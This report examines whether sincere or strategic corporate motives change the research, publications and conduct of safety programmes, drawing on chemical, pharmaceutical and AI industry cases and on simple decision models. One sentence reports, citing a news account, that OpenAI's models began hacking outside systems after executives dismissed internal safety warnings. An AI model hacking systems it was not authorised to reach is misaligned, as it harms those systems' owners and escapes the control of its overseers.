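# Do a company's motives for safety work change what the work produces?

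## What the question asks

A corporate safety programme is the work a company organises to find, study or reduce the harm that its products and operations may cause. Some companies employ their own researchers, and some pay universities or outside laboratories. Companies in the same trade may write a common code of practice, usually through their trade association. A company may also publicly promise, for instance, to hold back a product until it has passed certain tests. The law requires some of this work, and companies do the rest by choice, perhaps to protect their reputation, to keep lawmakers from imposing stricter rules, or because the people in charge want to prevent harm. The question is whether the motive makes any visible difference. Two companies with similar programmes and different motives might do different research, publish different results and respond differently when safety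 becomes expensive, or they might behave exactly alike.

Chemicals offer a plain example of an industry code. In 1991 the National Association of Chemical Distributors, a US trade association, adopted rules for its members' dealings with customers. Jennifer Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, quotes the central demands: members must work with customers on the proper use, handling and disposal of chemicals, and must "cease doing business with customers whose practices are inconsistent" with the code. (The manufacturers have a better-known code, Responsible Care, which dates from 1989.)

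In the drug industry, the typical safety programme consists of research. A manufacturer pays for clinical trials, many of them at university hospitals, in which some patients take the new drug and others take a placebo or an older drug. It keeps collecting reports of side effects after the drug goes on sale. Regulators require much of this, but the manufacturer still decides a good deal, such as which further trials to pay for and which rival drug to test against.

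AI companies combine in-house research with public commitments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does its own safety research. On September 29, 2026, it also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing". Among them are independent oversight at board level and reviews by evaluators from outside the company. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it was not law.

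The distributors' code and the accord are both forms of self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or trade association sets for itself beyond what the law requires. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses environmental codes in which the association sets goals that go further than government rules and gives members guidance on reaching them. The association then relies on its own oversight, outside verification and peer pressure to keep members in line. Codes vary a great deal in what they demand. By Nash's account, the American textile makers' code required members only to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns, which is much easier than dropping a careless customer, as the distributors promised to do. Self-regulation also operates internationally, where the Carnegie Endowment (1998),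 a Washington think tank, saw voluntary codes emerging in place of formal law on what corporations may and must do, after negotiations had largely failed.

### Three motives

Reputation is the most familiar motive. A company that looks careful may find it easier to win customers, recruit staff and raise money. Basu quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying at the signing of the accord, "Safety is how trust is earned." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

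Regulatory preemption is voluntary action a company takes to keep lawmakers or regulators from imposing something stricter. (Lawyers use "preemption" differently, for the power of federal law to override state law.) Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, discusses this motive alongside the reputational one. A company may hope to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that it is already solving the problem and that a costly law is unnecessary. For example, Juul, which makes nicotine vaping devices, restricted shop sales of the sweet and fruity flavours that appeal to teenagers. Malhotra reads this as an attempt to prevent a ban on all flavours or on all shop sales.

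The two motives differ in who benefits. A good reputation can belong to one company and set it apart from its rivals, but a law usually applies to the whole industry, so when companies head one off, those that did nothing to prevent it benefit too. In practice the distinction is less clear because, as Nash points out, the public tends to see makers of bulk commodities as a single group. After the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, chemical companies with no connection to the plant also had reputations to repair and reason to fear new laws.

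Conviction is the third motive. The people who run or fund the programme do the work because it reduces harm, and they are willing to make some sacrifice for it when no one rewards them. The definition includes this willingness because almost any executive could otherwise claim conviction. Conviction is the sincere motive, while reputation and regulatory preemption are strategic motives, because they lead the company to do safety work for what it gains in return.

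Bansal and Roth (2000), in *Why companies go green*, drew a similar division between competitiveness, legitimation and ecological responsibility from a study of 53 British and Japanese firms. These motives only roughly match the categories above, but they also separate what a firm gains from what it feels responsible for.

Real decisions mix these motives. MacDonald (2019), in *Corporate Moral Motivation*, imagines a greeting-card company that switches to recycled paper with everyone's support. The communications chief looks forward to the press release, the vice president for regulatory affairs wants to get ahead of new rules, and an employee on the shop floor thinks the switch is right. Whether such a company has a motive of its own is a hard problem in philosophy. A comparison of programmes can use a weaker standard, counting a motive to the extent that the company would have acted differently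 without it.

Even that is difficult to establish from what companies say. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology the company sells. A sincere company would write this, but so would one whose lawyers worried that investors would sue over an omitted risk. A cynic might add that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Most research on the subject has the same limitation. Researchers can find out who paid for a trial or what a company stood to lose from a law, but they can rarely find out what its directors believed. A finding that money changes results is therefore about incentives, and motives can only be inferred from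 it.

### Outputs and outcomes

An output is something that outsiders can observe a programme producing. Three outputs are worth comparing across companies and industries. The first is the research itself, meaning the questions that a company or its grantees take up and the methods they choose. The second is the results they publish, since a company can finish a study and not release it. The third is behaviour under competitive pressure, meaning what a company does with its safety practices and promises when keeping them would delay a product, lose a customer or let a rival move ahead.

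Each output can mislead. For published results, the standard worry is publication bias, which distorts the public record because some results are more likely to be published than others. Suppose a manufacturer runs twenty trials of a drug that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, about one of them will seem to show an effect by chance. If that trial favours the drug and is the only one published, readers will believe something false even if everything in the report is true. This can happen without anyone intending it, because researchers and editors may simply find null results dull.

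The concern with policies and promises is symbolic adoption, in which a company formally adopts a policy but leaves daily practice unchanged. Scholars also call this decoupling, because the written rule no longer affects the work. For example, a company can set up a telephone line for safety complaints in a week, announce it, and never investigate a call. An outsider who counts complaint lines would rate this company the same as one that follows up on every report.

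An outcome is a change in the harm itself, such as fewer poisonings, fewer burns or fewer patients with a damaged liver. A paper or a policy is an output, however good it is. For example, Nash explains that verifiers in the chemical manufacturers' own system would check whether a company had a documented plan for responding to a transport accident, but not whether it was effective, so a company could pass with a plan that didn't work.

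The gap exists partly because a programme can solve a problem for the company without solving one for anybody else. *Perspectives on symbolic corporate environmentalism*, a chapter on voluntary environmental measures, makes this distinction for what managers call "green solutions". Some reduce waste or emissions, some deal with a threat from activists or a poor score in an ethical investment ranking, and some do both.

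Companies should be judged by their outputs as well as their outcomes, because accidents are partly luck and a careful plant can have one while a careless plant goes years without. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) takes this approach to companies whose employees have broken the law. Under it, prosecutors may give a company credit for a well-designed compliance programme even if the programme failed to prevent an offence. The gravest harms that people fear from AI have not happened yet, so AI companies can be compared mainly by their research, publications and conduct.

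### Two opening positions

Some people think motives do not matter if the work is good. MacDonald explains what a motive is by describing someone on a dock who throws a canoe paddle to a drowning man. He may do it because the man is a friend or because the man owes him money. The paddle floats in either case, and a sound toxicity test likewise remains sound whatever the company hoped to gain from it. Other scientists can repeat the test.

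A wish for good publicity can also push a company into real changes. American forest and paper companies commissioned opinion polls in the late 1980s and early 1990s and found that much of the public distrusted them. The board of their trade association concluded that public relations would not be enough. "Credibility can be enhanced only if we have clear behavioral changes", the members wrote, in a passage that Nash quotes. That is a reputational motive stated openly, and it led them towards a forestry code. (Whether a code of this kind changes what happens in a forest is another matter.)

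This side also has the practical argument that the work is easier to inspect than the motive. *Beware safety-washing* is an essay about presenting work as safety work when it does little for safety. It advises critics to call out organisations for things that are bad on their merits, and to explain why the work they present doesn't adequately address the risk. Critics can do both without knowing what anyone in the company believes.

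Others object that motives decide what happens where nobody is looking. Outsiders can judge only the work that reaches them. They cannot repeat a study that the company chose not to run, and they are not present when someone proposes to launch before the tests are finished. On the dock, a creditor might hesitate if the paddle were worth more than the debt. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of the warnings only afterwards. This is good evidence that important decisions happen out of sight, but it shows little about motive, since executives who cared a great deal about safety could also have misjudged the warnings.

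*Perspectives on symbolic corporate environmentalism* sets out the views of critical scholars of corporate environmentalism, who would go further. A large company has the money and the communications staff to influence which problems people discuss. Even if it studies one hazard very well, the public learns nothing from that study about another hazard the company preferred not to study.

The disagreement seems to be more about how much outsiders can see than about motives. If outsiders could see everything, they could judge the work directly, without needing to know why the company did it. Since they see only part of it, they have to guess at the rest, and the company's motive is one possible guide. The threat of inspection or the amount of money at stake might predict hidden conduct better than the chief executive's sincerity does. Sincerity is also not always reassuring, because people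 with strong convictions can talk themselves into taking a risk when they are sure that a competitor would handle it worse.

### Who needs an answer

MacDonald argues that the right policy depends on what motivates the company, so regulators need to understand its motives before choosing their tools. Moral appeals may work on managers who already care, and the threat of public shaming may work on a company that fears bad publicity. If the company is motivated by money, fines, taxes and rebates work better, and a regulator who misjudges this may spend years on persuasion that doesn't work.

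Prosecutors also have to form a view, and the U.S. Department of Justice gives them three questions about a company's compliance programme: whether it is well designed, whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith", and whether it works in practice. The department immediately restates the second question, which sounds like one about sincerity, as whether the programme has enough resources and authority to function. The *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) repeats the three questions. In effect, prosecutors examine the programme's budget and chain of command in place of a motive they cannot observe. This is sensible, although a company that knows the test can fund a programme just to pass it.

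Employees have a personal stake in a company's motives. A researcher who joins to work on safety is betting that the company will take her findings seriously even when they are inconvenient, and an engineer who reports a fault is betting that his manager wants to know about it. Working there gives them less insight into those motives than one might expect. MacDonald warns that staff may absorb the official account of why the company acts, or assume that the company shares their own reasons.

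The public has an interest in a company's motives both as customers and as voters. Customers may take the motives as a clue to the quality of what the company sells, or may just want to buy from people who share their values, though MacDonald adds that knowing the motives is of little use to someone with no other supplier. Voters have more at stake. If Malhotra is right about what companies hope for, a company runs a voluntary programme partly to persuade citizens that they don't need a law. Citizens who are persuaded rely on the programme continuing once the threat of a law has gone, but the company has no reason to continue it if that threat was its only motive.

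## What it means for a company to have a motive

A company's motive is harder to see than its intention, or what it plans to do. In an example from MacDonald, Walmart displays efficient light bulbs prominently and sells them cheaply. A shopper can guess that Walmart intends to sell a lot of bulbs, but not whether it wants to help the environment, placate critics or profit from a fashion for sustainability.

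A person's motives lie in their mind, but a company has no mind in the ordinary sense, so some philosophers conclude that it cannot have motives. MacDonald thinks this conclusion is hasty and points to work by Peter French and Denis Arnold, who hold that a company can have intentions because it can form plans, even if it has no beliefs or desires. A similar defence might work for motives, but someone would have to say which facts about a company make up its motive. MacDonald considers its policies, the incentives it gives employees, and the motives of its board and staff, and finds no consensus on which of these count. A study of safety programmes needs at least a working definition of motive that is precise enough for two researchers to look for the same evidence.

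### Leaders, procedures and counterfactuals

On the simplest account, a company's motives are the motives of the people who run it. This works well when those people agree. MacDonald imagines a drug company whose staff see nothing wrong with its sales practices but change them because prosecutors are threatening to act. The company's motive is clearly to avoid prosecution. The account also makes sense of conduct that contradicts a company's official aims. MacDonald argues that to understand the accounting fraud at Enron, one has to look past the written goal of shareholder value to the egos of executives such as Andrew Fastow and Jeffrey Skilling.

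But leaders who agree on doing something often disagree about why they are doing it. MacDonald concludes that there may be no answer, even in principle, to why the greeting-card company switched to recycled paper. A safety programme can also run for years after the executive who started it has left.

On a procedural account, by contrast, a company's motives are the reasons its decision-making responds to. These depend on who has to approve a product launch, what evidence they see and what employees earn bonuses for. If a review board can stop a launch because of a bad toxicity result, and has done so, the company responds to harm, whatever its directors feel. If the board can only delay the launch until the press office has a statement ready, the company is responding to embarrassment. Outsiders with enough access could check this, roughly as prosecutors do when they examine a compliance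 programme's authority and budget. They would have to look at the procedures in use, though, because people often deviate from written policy, as MacDonald points out.

The counterfactual account defines a motive by what the company would do without it. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on safety research. It would spend $4 million if customers and lawmakers lost interest, and $8 million if its leaders stopped caring about harm but the outside rewards remained. The company therefore has both motives, but losing the strategic one would reduce its spending more, by $6 million rather than $2 million.

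The two losses add up to only $8 million, because the company would spend the other $2 million for either reason alone. This is a known difficulty with counterfactual tests. If each motive is sufficient, removing either one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The researcher can avoid this mistake by also considering what would happen if both were removed. Ending research for financial reasons does not show that a company was insincere. The company might be going bankrupt, or it might drop one programme to pay for another that prevents more harm.

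The counterfactual account seems the most useful of the three for predicting output. It describes what would happen under conditions that sometimes occur, and it allows a motive to be stronger or weaker. The other two are still useful as evidence, because the leaders' beliefs and the company's procedures are what would keep the work going if the reward disappeared.

### The hired researcher and the founder's brand

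Suppose an executive at an AI company sets up a safety laboratory to impress legislators, and hires a researcher who takes the job because she wants to prevent harm. On the leaders' account, the laboratory is strategic, but this leaves out the fact that she chooses the experiments. On the procedural account, her concern about harm has become one of the company's reasons if a worrying result reaches the people who decide on launches and they have to deal with it, but not if her reports go only to the lobbying department.

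The counterfactual account gives different answers for different decisions. Without the legislators, the executive would close the laboratory, so its existence has a strategic motive. While it is open, however, the researcher would run the same experiments whether or not any legislator cared, so her choice of experiments has a sincere one. This seems right, and it suggests attaching motives to particular decisions instead of to the company as a whole. (The hiring decision is still the executive's, and he may pick an honest researcher whose methods tend to favour the company, which is the bias known as industrial selection.)

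A founder whose conviction is also the company's brand is a harder case, because customers may buy the product partly because the founder seems sincere. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Companies Practice Corporate Social Responsibility* notes that the rewards for good deeds may depend on noble motivations, because consumers want to buy from companies "whose hearts are in the right place". If so, customers are paying for the sincerity itself, and the company's reward rises and falls with the founder's conviction. The clothing company Patagonia may be an example. *Mirror Versus Substitute* (Jasinenko, Brieger and Haack, 2024) describes it as often praised for a substantive approach that includes charitable giving, political activism and recycling. These activities cost money, and many customers know the company for them.

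Under the leaders' account, such a founder's company would be sincere. The procedural account would be hard to apply, since the safety staff and the marketing staff would approve the same measures. Applying the counterfactual account requires finding decisions where acting on conviction and protecting the brand would lead to different choices. A founder who quietly spends money on fixing a hazard that no customer has heard of gives better evidence of conviction than one who advertises the repair. A change of ownership can also provide evidence, since the brand may keep its value for some years after the founder sells the company. If the new owners cut the safety work that customers cannot see, the founder's conviction had probably sustained it.

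### Mixed motives at several levels

People at different levels of a large company may have different motives for its safety programme. An investor may want to avoid lawsuits, the board may fear regulation, a manager may want a bigger department, and a researcher may want to know whether the product is dangerous. The researcher has most influence over methods, the manager over topics and publication, and the board over whether the programme continues in a bad year. A sincere researcher may therefore make an experiment more trustworthy without making the company more likely to keep its promises.

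Individual managers have mixed views too. *Strategic and Moral Motivation for Corporate Social Responsibility* (van de Ven and Graafland, 2006) reports a survey of managers at Dutch firms about corporate social responsibility (CSR), a broad term for what companies do for society and the environment, including safety work. Most research on corporate motives concerns CSR. About 74% of the managers agreed that their firm's CSR efforts would help its finances in the long term, and 81% agreed that responsible behaviour was a moral duty, so more than half must have agreed with both. Managers who saw a moral duty were somewhat more likely to expect a financial benefit as well (the correlation was 0.366, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

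A company can have sincere motives for work it does under outside pressure, and strategic motives for work it does voluntarily. *Embracing corporate social responsibility* (Veenstra, 2025) classifies motives by whether the company values the work for its own sake or as a means to something else, and separately by whether the push comes from inside or outside. The combinations give four profiles. A company might begin safety testing because a regulator insists and come to value it for its own sake. Another might start without outside pressure, to avoid the cost of accidents.

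Motives can also affect each other. Van de Ven and Graafland warn against dwelling on the financial benefits of responsibility, citing economic research in which outside rewards weakened people's inner motivation. A person who feels controlled by a reward may stop regarding the act as a duty. If this happens in companies, rewarding safety work could reduce how much of it would continue if the reward were removed.

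For these reasons, whether a company's motives are sincere or strategic is a matter of degree, which can differ between parts of the same programme. A useful answer would distinguish between those parts, for example by saying that most of the company's spending depends on public attention but its testing standards do not.

### Motive and performance

MacDonald holds that motives matter morally because they indicate values more directly than intentions do. A shop may slash its prices because it cares about poor customers, or because it lacks respect for fair competition. He adds that even a strict consequentialist, who judges conduct only by its results, should care about motives that persist and are likely to affect what happens later.

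Economists have separated motive from conduct because the same conduct can have several causes. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, distinguishes three motives for a company to redistribute some of its resources to others: profit, altruism and the threat of action by activists. According to *The economics and politics of corporate social performance* (2009), a summary from the Dutch business school TIAS, Baron and his later co-authors Maretno Harjoto and Hoje Jo reserve "responsibility" for activity that involves a moral duty. It says they use "performance" for any private provision of public goods, or redistribution, that goes beyond the law, whatever the reason.

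A company that loses money on good works may be responding to activists rather than acting from conviction, so the loss alone doesn't show its motive. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Social Pressures Affect Corporate Strategy and Performance* reports Baron's conclusion that social pressure generally raises social performance while hurting financial performance. Activists also tend to pick companies that already seem responsible, which the article calls "soft targets". Starbucks' reputation for responsibility, for example, attracted protests demanding that it sell fair-trade coffee. Conviction may thus bring on pressure, and a researcher who finds both in the same company will have trouble telling which one led it to act.

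### How researchers measure motive

The most direct way to learn a company's motives is to ask its managers. Van de Ven and Graafland compared managers' moral and strategic views, described above, with what their firms said they did on 31 points, from health and safety instruction for staff to complaints procedures for customers. After allowing for size and industry, they found a correlation of 0.35 between the moral view and overall effort, against 0.10 for the strategic view. The gap was also wide for formal tools such as codes of conduct and ethics training (0.32 against 0.09). For treatment of customers, the strategic view had the higher correlation (0.40 against 0.32), perhaps because customers notice bad products and punish the seller. Graafland also finds, in *Intrinsic versus extrinsic motivations*, that moral motives drive responsibility more than strategic ones do, though earlier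 research had given mixed results.

These findings are some of the best direct evidence that conviction matters, but they are weak. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in effort. Van de Ven and Graafland sent out 1,518 questionnaires and got 111 back, a response rate of 7%, and they acknowledge that active firms were probably more likely to reply. Managers reported both their opinions and their firm's effort in the same questionnaire, so a manager with an overly favorable view of the firm would have raised both scores. The survey was anonymous, which gave managers less reason to exaggerate but didn't prevent self-deception. A manager can also believe that safety pays while doing the work for some other reason, so the strategic question measures a belief more than a motive.

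Neither question covered what the manager would give up. Jasinenko and colleagues come closer by defining motivation as an individual's willingness to sacrifice their own resources to improve the organisation's contribution to the common good. In two experiments, they varied the circumstances described to participants, and then they surveyed managers about their real situations. Motivation was highest where regulation was strict and people trusted political institutions. This method has the advantage of measuring motive without looking at what any company has produced. But participants give up nothing in an imaginary scenario, and a manager's company may not share his or her willingness to make sacrifices.

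Interviews allow follow-up questions but still depend on what managers choose to say. Bansal and Roth, who relied heavily on interviews, traced managers' reported motives to three conditions: how much individuals in the firm cared about the environment, how prominent the issue was, and how closely connected the firms and other organisations in the field were. Only the first is about conviction inside the firm. A manager may honestly report a sense of responsibility that would have had little effect in an industry where firms were watched less closely.

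An internal memo written before a decision may record reasons that the company would never publish. But outsiders mostly obtain these documents through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries, which tend to follow a scandal, so there is much less of this evidence about companies that behaved well. Internal writers also adapt their arguments to their readers. An engineer who wants to prevent burns may tell the finance director that recalls are expensive, because that is the argument the finance director will accept.

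This problem is worse in public statements. Lohmeyer and Jackson (2023), in *Vocabularies of Motive for Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied documents from German business associations, state agencies, unions and campaign groups between 1970 and 2014. Following the sociologist C. Wright Mills, they treat motives as justifications that a given audience accepts at a given time. Over the period studied, the "business case", the argument that responsibility pays, replaced moral justifications and those based on a company's relations with others. Readers of such documents can't easily tell whether German managers had become more calculating or had only started to talk that way.

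Some researchers study a company's motives by looking at when it acts. Shabana argues in *Two Essays on the Nature and Practice of Corporate Social Responsibility* that the first companies to publish social reports do so because their business, public profile or past record has put their legitimacy in question. Later companies publish because others already do, so their own characteristics explain less of the decision. Timing can therefore separate companies with a specific problem from companies that copy others, but it is poor evidence of conviction, since on Shabana's theory the early companies are also protecting themselves.

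The last common method is to compare a company with its peers and treat unusually good performance as a sign of commitment. But in the Dutch survey, large firms did more than small ones on most points, which van de Ven and Graafland attribute partly to large firms' greater visibility and the lower relative cost of formal tools. Baron adds that the best performer may be the company under the most pressure.

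### Does the motive predict the type of action?

*Do Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Dare, 2018) is the study closest to this report's question. Dare tested whether a firm's primary motive for CSR is associated with a particular type of activity. The motives were instrumental (self-interest), relational (good relations with the people and groups around the firm) and moral. The activities were strategic, responsive or artificial, a classification that extends one by the management scholars Michael Porter and Mark Kramer. Dare developed quantitative measures of motives and activities and found that a firm's motive influences the type of activity it performs.

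This supports the view that companies' motives affect what they do, specifically the kind of work they choose, which total spending would not reveal. Dare calls the research exploratory, which seems right. Classifying each firm by its primary motive hides the mixed motives described above. Managers may also describe their motives to fit activities they have already chosen, which would produce the same pattern with cause and effect reversed.

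*The relationship between motivations and actions in corporate social responsibility* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing 25 business-school teaching cases, and identifies four patterns linking motives to actions. Teaching cases tell a story in detail, but their writers choose companies that illustrate a lesson, and a writer who wants the story to make sense tends to supply a motive that fits the action.

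### The circularity problem

Suppose a company abandons a safety pledge when a competitor catches up. Commentators conclude that the company was never sincere. Someone then cites it as evidence that insincere companies abandon their pledges. This argument is circular, because the only evidence for the motive was the behaviour that the motive is supposed to explain. No case could count against it, since a company that kept its pledge would have counted as sincere.

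Researchers can make the same mistake less obviously. Dare cites earlier work suggesting that a firm's CSR programmes provide information about its intrinsic values. That may be true, but anyone who infers the values from the programmes cannot then use the values to explain the programmes. Dare avoids the simplest version of this circular reasoning by measuring motive and type separately. Even so, it is hard to call an activity "artificial" without already having some idea of what the company wanted from it.

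Definitions can also make the argument circular. *Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a systematic review of research on corporate environmental management, found that scholars distinguish symbolic from substantive action by the intent behind it, the depth of the operational changes, or the environmental results. If symbolic action means action with a strategic intent, then strategic motives lead to symbolic action by definition. Researchers can test the link only if they define symbolic action by the depth of the changes or by the results, and measure the motive separately.

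Correspondence bias, which MacDonald highlights, is another reason to be careful. It is the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's lasting character when the situation would explain it fully, and observers of companies are prone to it too. A firm that cuts its safety budget in a recession looks callous, although most firms in its position might have done the same.

Independent evidence of motive must predate the output in question and come from a different source. Minutes of an earlier, unrelated decision might show why the company made it. Pay rules might reward managers for reporting hazards, or penalise them for delays. A record of spending on a danger that no outsider knew about would be especially strong evidence, and adopting safety measures without any threat of sanctions is another possible sign. To guard against hindsight, one team of researchers could rate each company's motives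 from documents up to a certain date, while a second team rated its later conduct without seeing those ratings.

The strongest test would add a change in rewards that the companies did not cause, such as the sudden collapse of a bill they had all feared. If the ratings reflect real differences in motive, companies rated high for conviction should keep more of their safety work than similar companies rated low. Researchers would need to wait until budgets had come up for renewal before making the comparison, because contracts, staff and habit can keep a programme running for a year or two after everyone in charge has lost interest.

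## When the two motives should lead to the same work and when they should not

Sincere and strategic companies will do much of the same safety work, because plenty of work both prevents harm and pays for itself. Anyone who wants to know whether motives matter has to find the cases where the two kinds of company should behave differently. A toy model is enough for this. Suppose a company goes ahead with a safety project if

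pR + sH > c

Here c is the cost of the project, p is the chance that outsiders notice it, R is the reward if they do, H is the harm it prevents, and s is the weight the company gives to that harm. c, R and H are in millions of dollars. The model and its numbers are invented, and are useful only for showing what each motive implies.

A purely strategic company has s = 0, so it gives no weight to harm to other people. A fully sincere company has s = 1 and treats a dollar of harm to others like a dollar of its own losses. The reward counts for both, since a sincere company also needs money to operate.

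### Visible and hidden projects

A hypothetical chemical company could inspect its customers' warehouses and announce the results. The inspections cost 6 and prevent 4 of harm. Outsiders are 90% likely to notice them, and the company earns 10 if they do. The expected reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which exceeds the cost, so a strategic company goes ahead. A sincere company also counts the harm prevented, for a total of 13, so it goes ahead too. Observers can't tell the two companies apart, because their different motives lead to the same visible behaviour. This is called observational equivalence.

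The company could also replace corroded valves at a remote depot. This would also cost 6 and earn 10 if outsiders noticed, but the chance of that is only 10%, so the expected reward is 1. New valves would prevent 8 of harm, twice as much as the inspections. A strategic company leaves the old valves in place because the expected reward is less than the cost. A sincere company also counts the harm prevented, which brings the total benefit to 9, so it replaces them.

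The difference is real but hard to study, because it appears in work that outsiders have a 10% chance of seeing. Making that work visible enough would also remove the difference. If an inspector's visits raised the chance above 60% at the depot, the strategic company would replace the valves too.

Now suppose the cost of each project rises to 10. The strategic company drops the inspections, which are worth only 9 to it. The sincere company keeps the inspections but drops the valves, which are still worth only 9 to it. If a former employee told a newspaper about the valves, the sincere company would look like a fraud, because it kept the project everyone could see and cancelled an obscure one that prevented twice as much harm. But it kept the inspections only because the publicity they brought helped justify their cost. Dropping safety work therefore doesn't prove that a company was insincere,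 even when the dropped work prevented more harm than the work it kept.

Losing the reward has a different effect from a rise in cost. Suppose each project costs 6 again, but the public loses interest and R falls to zero. The strategic company stops all the projects. The sincere company stops the inspections, because they prevent only 4 of harm, but keeps replacing valves.

| | Who inspects the warehouses? | Who replaces the valves? |
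|---|---|---|
| Cost 6, reward 10 | Both | Sincere company only |
| Cost 10, reward 10 | Sincere company only | Neither |
| Cost 6, no reward | Neither | Sincere company only |

When rewards shrink, a sincere company should keep the projects that prevent the most harm for their cost, while a strategic company should keep those that still get noticed. The projects a company keeps are therefore better evidence of its motive than the number it abandons, since both kinds of company abandon some.

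Most real companies presumably have an s between 0 and 1, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. With s = 0.5, a company would keep its inspections when the cost rose to 10, because 9 + 2 is more than 10. Observers might reasonably call that commitment, but the same company would never replace the valves, because that requires s to be above 0.625 even at the lower cost.

### Publishing a bad result

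Whether a strategic company publishes a bad result also depends on the penalty for hiding it. Suppose a company's own study finds that a product is more toxic than anyone thought. Publishing the result would cost 5 in lost sales. Hiding it would cost nothing unless somebody found out, and then it would cost 20 in fines, lawsuits and lost trust. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected penalty is 4, and a strategic company hides the result. At 40% the expected penalty is 8, and the same company publishes, though its motive hasn't changed. The switch comes at 25%, where the expected penalty equals the lost sales.

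A sincere company also counts the harm that readers of the study would avoid. If it values avoiding that harm at 3, it publishes whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. Below 10% it hides the result, as the other company does, because hiding still has the smaller expected loss. At that value, the two companies behave differently only when the chance of discovery is between 10% and 25%. If publishing would prevent more than 5 of harm, the sincere company would publish whatever the chance of discovery. Either company would publish a bad result that a regulator already has on file.

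### What one observation is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a single act of candour should change an outsider's mind. Suppose the outsider starts from even odds that a company is sincere, and believes that sincere companies publish bad results 80% of the time and strategic ones 40% of the time. After the company publishes one, the probability that it is sincere is

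(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

It may be easier to picture 200 companies, half of them sincere. Of the 120 that publish, 80 are sincere, which is 67%.

Now suppose that customers and reporters start to admire companies that admit their faults, so candour becomes good marketing. Strategic companies respond by publishing their bad results 70% of the time. Of the 200 companies, 150 now publish, and only 80 of those, or 53%, are sincere. An outsider now learns almost nothing about a company's motives from seeing it publish, although the public has more bad results to read than before.

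Concealment is stronger evidence than publication in this example. If outsiders discover a hidden result, the probability that the company is sincere falls from 50% to 25% at the original rates, and to 40% once candour is good marketing. The starting estimate also matters, so an outsider who thinks that only one company in ten is sincere should raise that figure to only about 18% after one publication, which is still far too low to trust the company.

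Repeated publications of bad results are probably not independent evidence that a company is sincere. If they were, two would bring the probability of sincerity to 80% and three to 89%. But a strategic company that faces a 40% chance of discovery publishes every time for the same reason, so its tenth bad result adds little evidence to the first. An observation under different conditions is more informative. If sincere companies replace valves at remote depots 60% of the time and strategic ones 5% of the time, learning of one replacement raises the outsider's probability that the company is sincere from 50% to 92%.

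In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole model people who differ in altruism and greed, and who also care about their reputation or self-respect. Rewards and punishments, including those that affect only a person's image, "create doubt about the true motive" for a good deed. This doubt can partly cancel the effect of a reward, or even reduce the total number of good deeds, because someone who acts partly to look generous gets less credit once everybody knows that generosity is rewarded. The theory is about individuals, but a company that promotes itself as honest seems to face much the same problem.

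### Heading off a law

In the toy model, the reward is just a number. With regulatory preemption, it is the cost of the law that a company avoids, and it depends on what the law's supporters decide to do. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats those supporters as consumers who could enter politics to demand regulation, but only at some cost. Firms can keep them out of politics through voluntary restraint. In standard models of market entry, an established firm deters a rival by making entry less profitable, whereas here firms deter consumers by overinvesting in something that makes the consumers better off.

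Suppose, for example, that a strict pollution law would be worth 10 to consumers, and campaigning for it would cost them 3. If the firms do nothing, consumers campaign. If the firms voluntarily clean up enough to be worth 7.5, the law would add only 2.5, which is less than the campaign would cost, so consumers don't campaign. The firms have avoided the law by providing three quarters of its benefit. Consumers end up with 7.5, slightly more than the 7 they would have had from the law after the cost of the campaign. Purely strategic behaviour has made everyone in the example better off, but it has also left some pollution that the law would have removed.

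The model implies that firms should do more when campaigning is easier. If a campaign cost consumers only 1, the firms would have to provide more than 9 to prevent it, and if it cost 12, they could do nothing without provoking one. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. As they expected, a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases.

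This is good evidence that a threat of regulation affects conduct, but weaker evidence about why firms respond. Rising public concern might both bring new members to conservation groups and change the minds of people who run chemical plants. Some of the reductions would then be sincerely motivated, and no one could tell how many from data on releases and memberships.

The mechanism also depends on whether consumers will accept less than the law would give them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

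That last finding means that large and small firms have different reasons to join. A market leader may know that the programme will fail without it, but a small company's absence would hardly affect the chance of a law, so it gets little in return for its effort. Costly participation by a small company should therefore be somewhat better evidence of conviction, unless its trade association or largest customers are forcing it to take part.

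Preemption can also backfire. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which announcements of new corporate practices could increase public support for legislation, possibly because they made people see the issue as one that needs regulating. The effect varied with people's political orientation. If strategic companies expect this reaction, they may prefer to make improvements quietly or not at all, and publicity is then no longer a reliable sign of a strategic motive. The paper's results and those of Malhotra and colleagues may both be right, since the same programme can reassure some audiences and alarm others.

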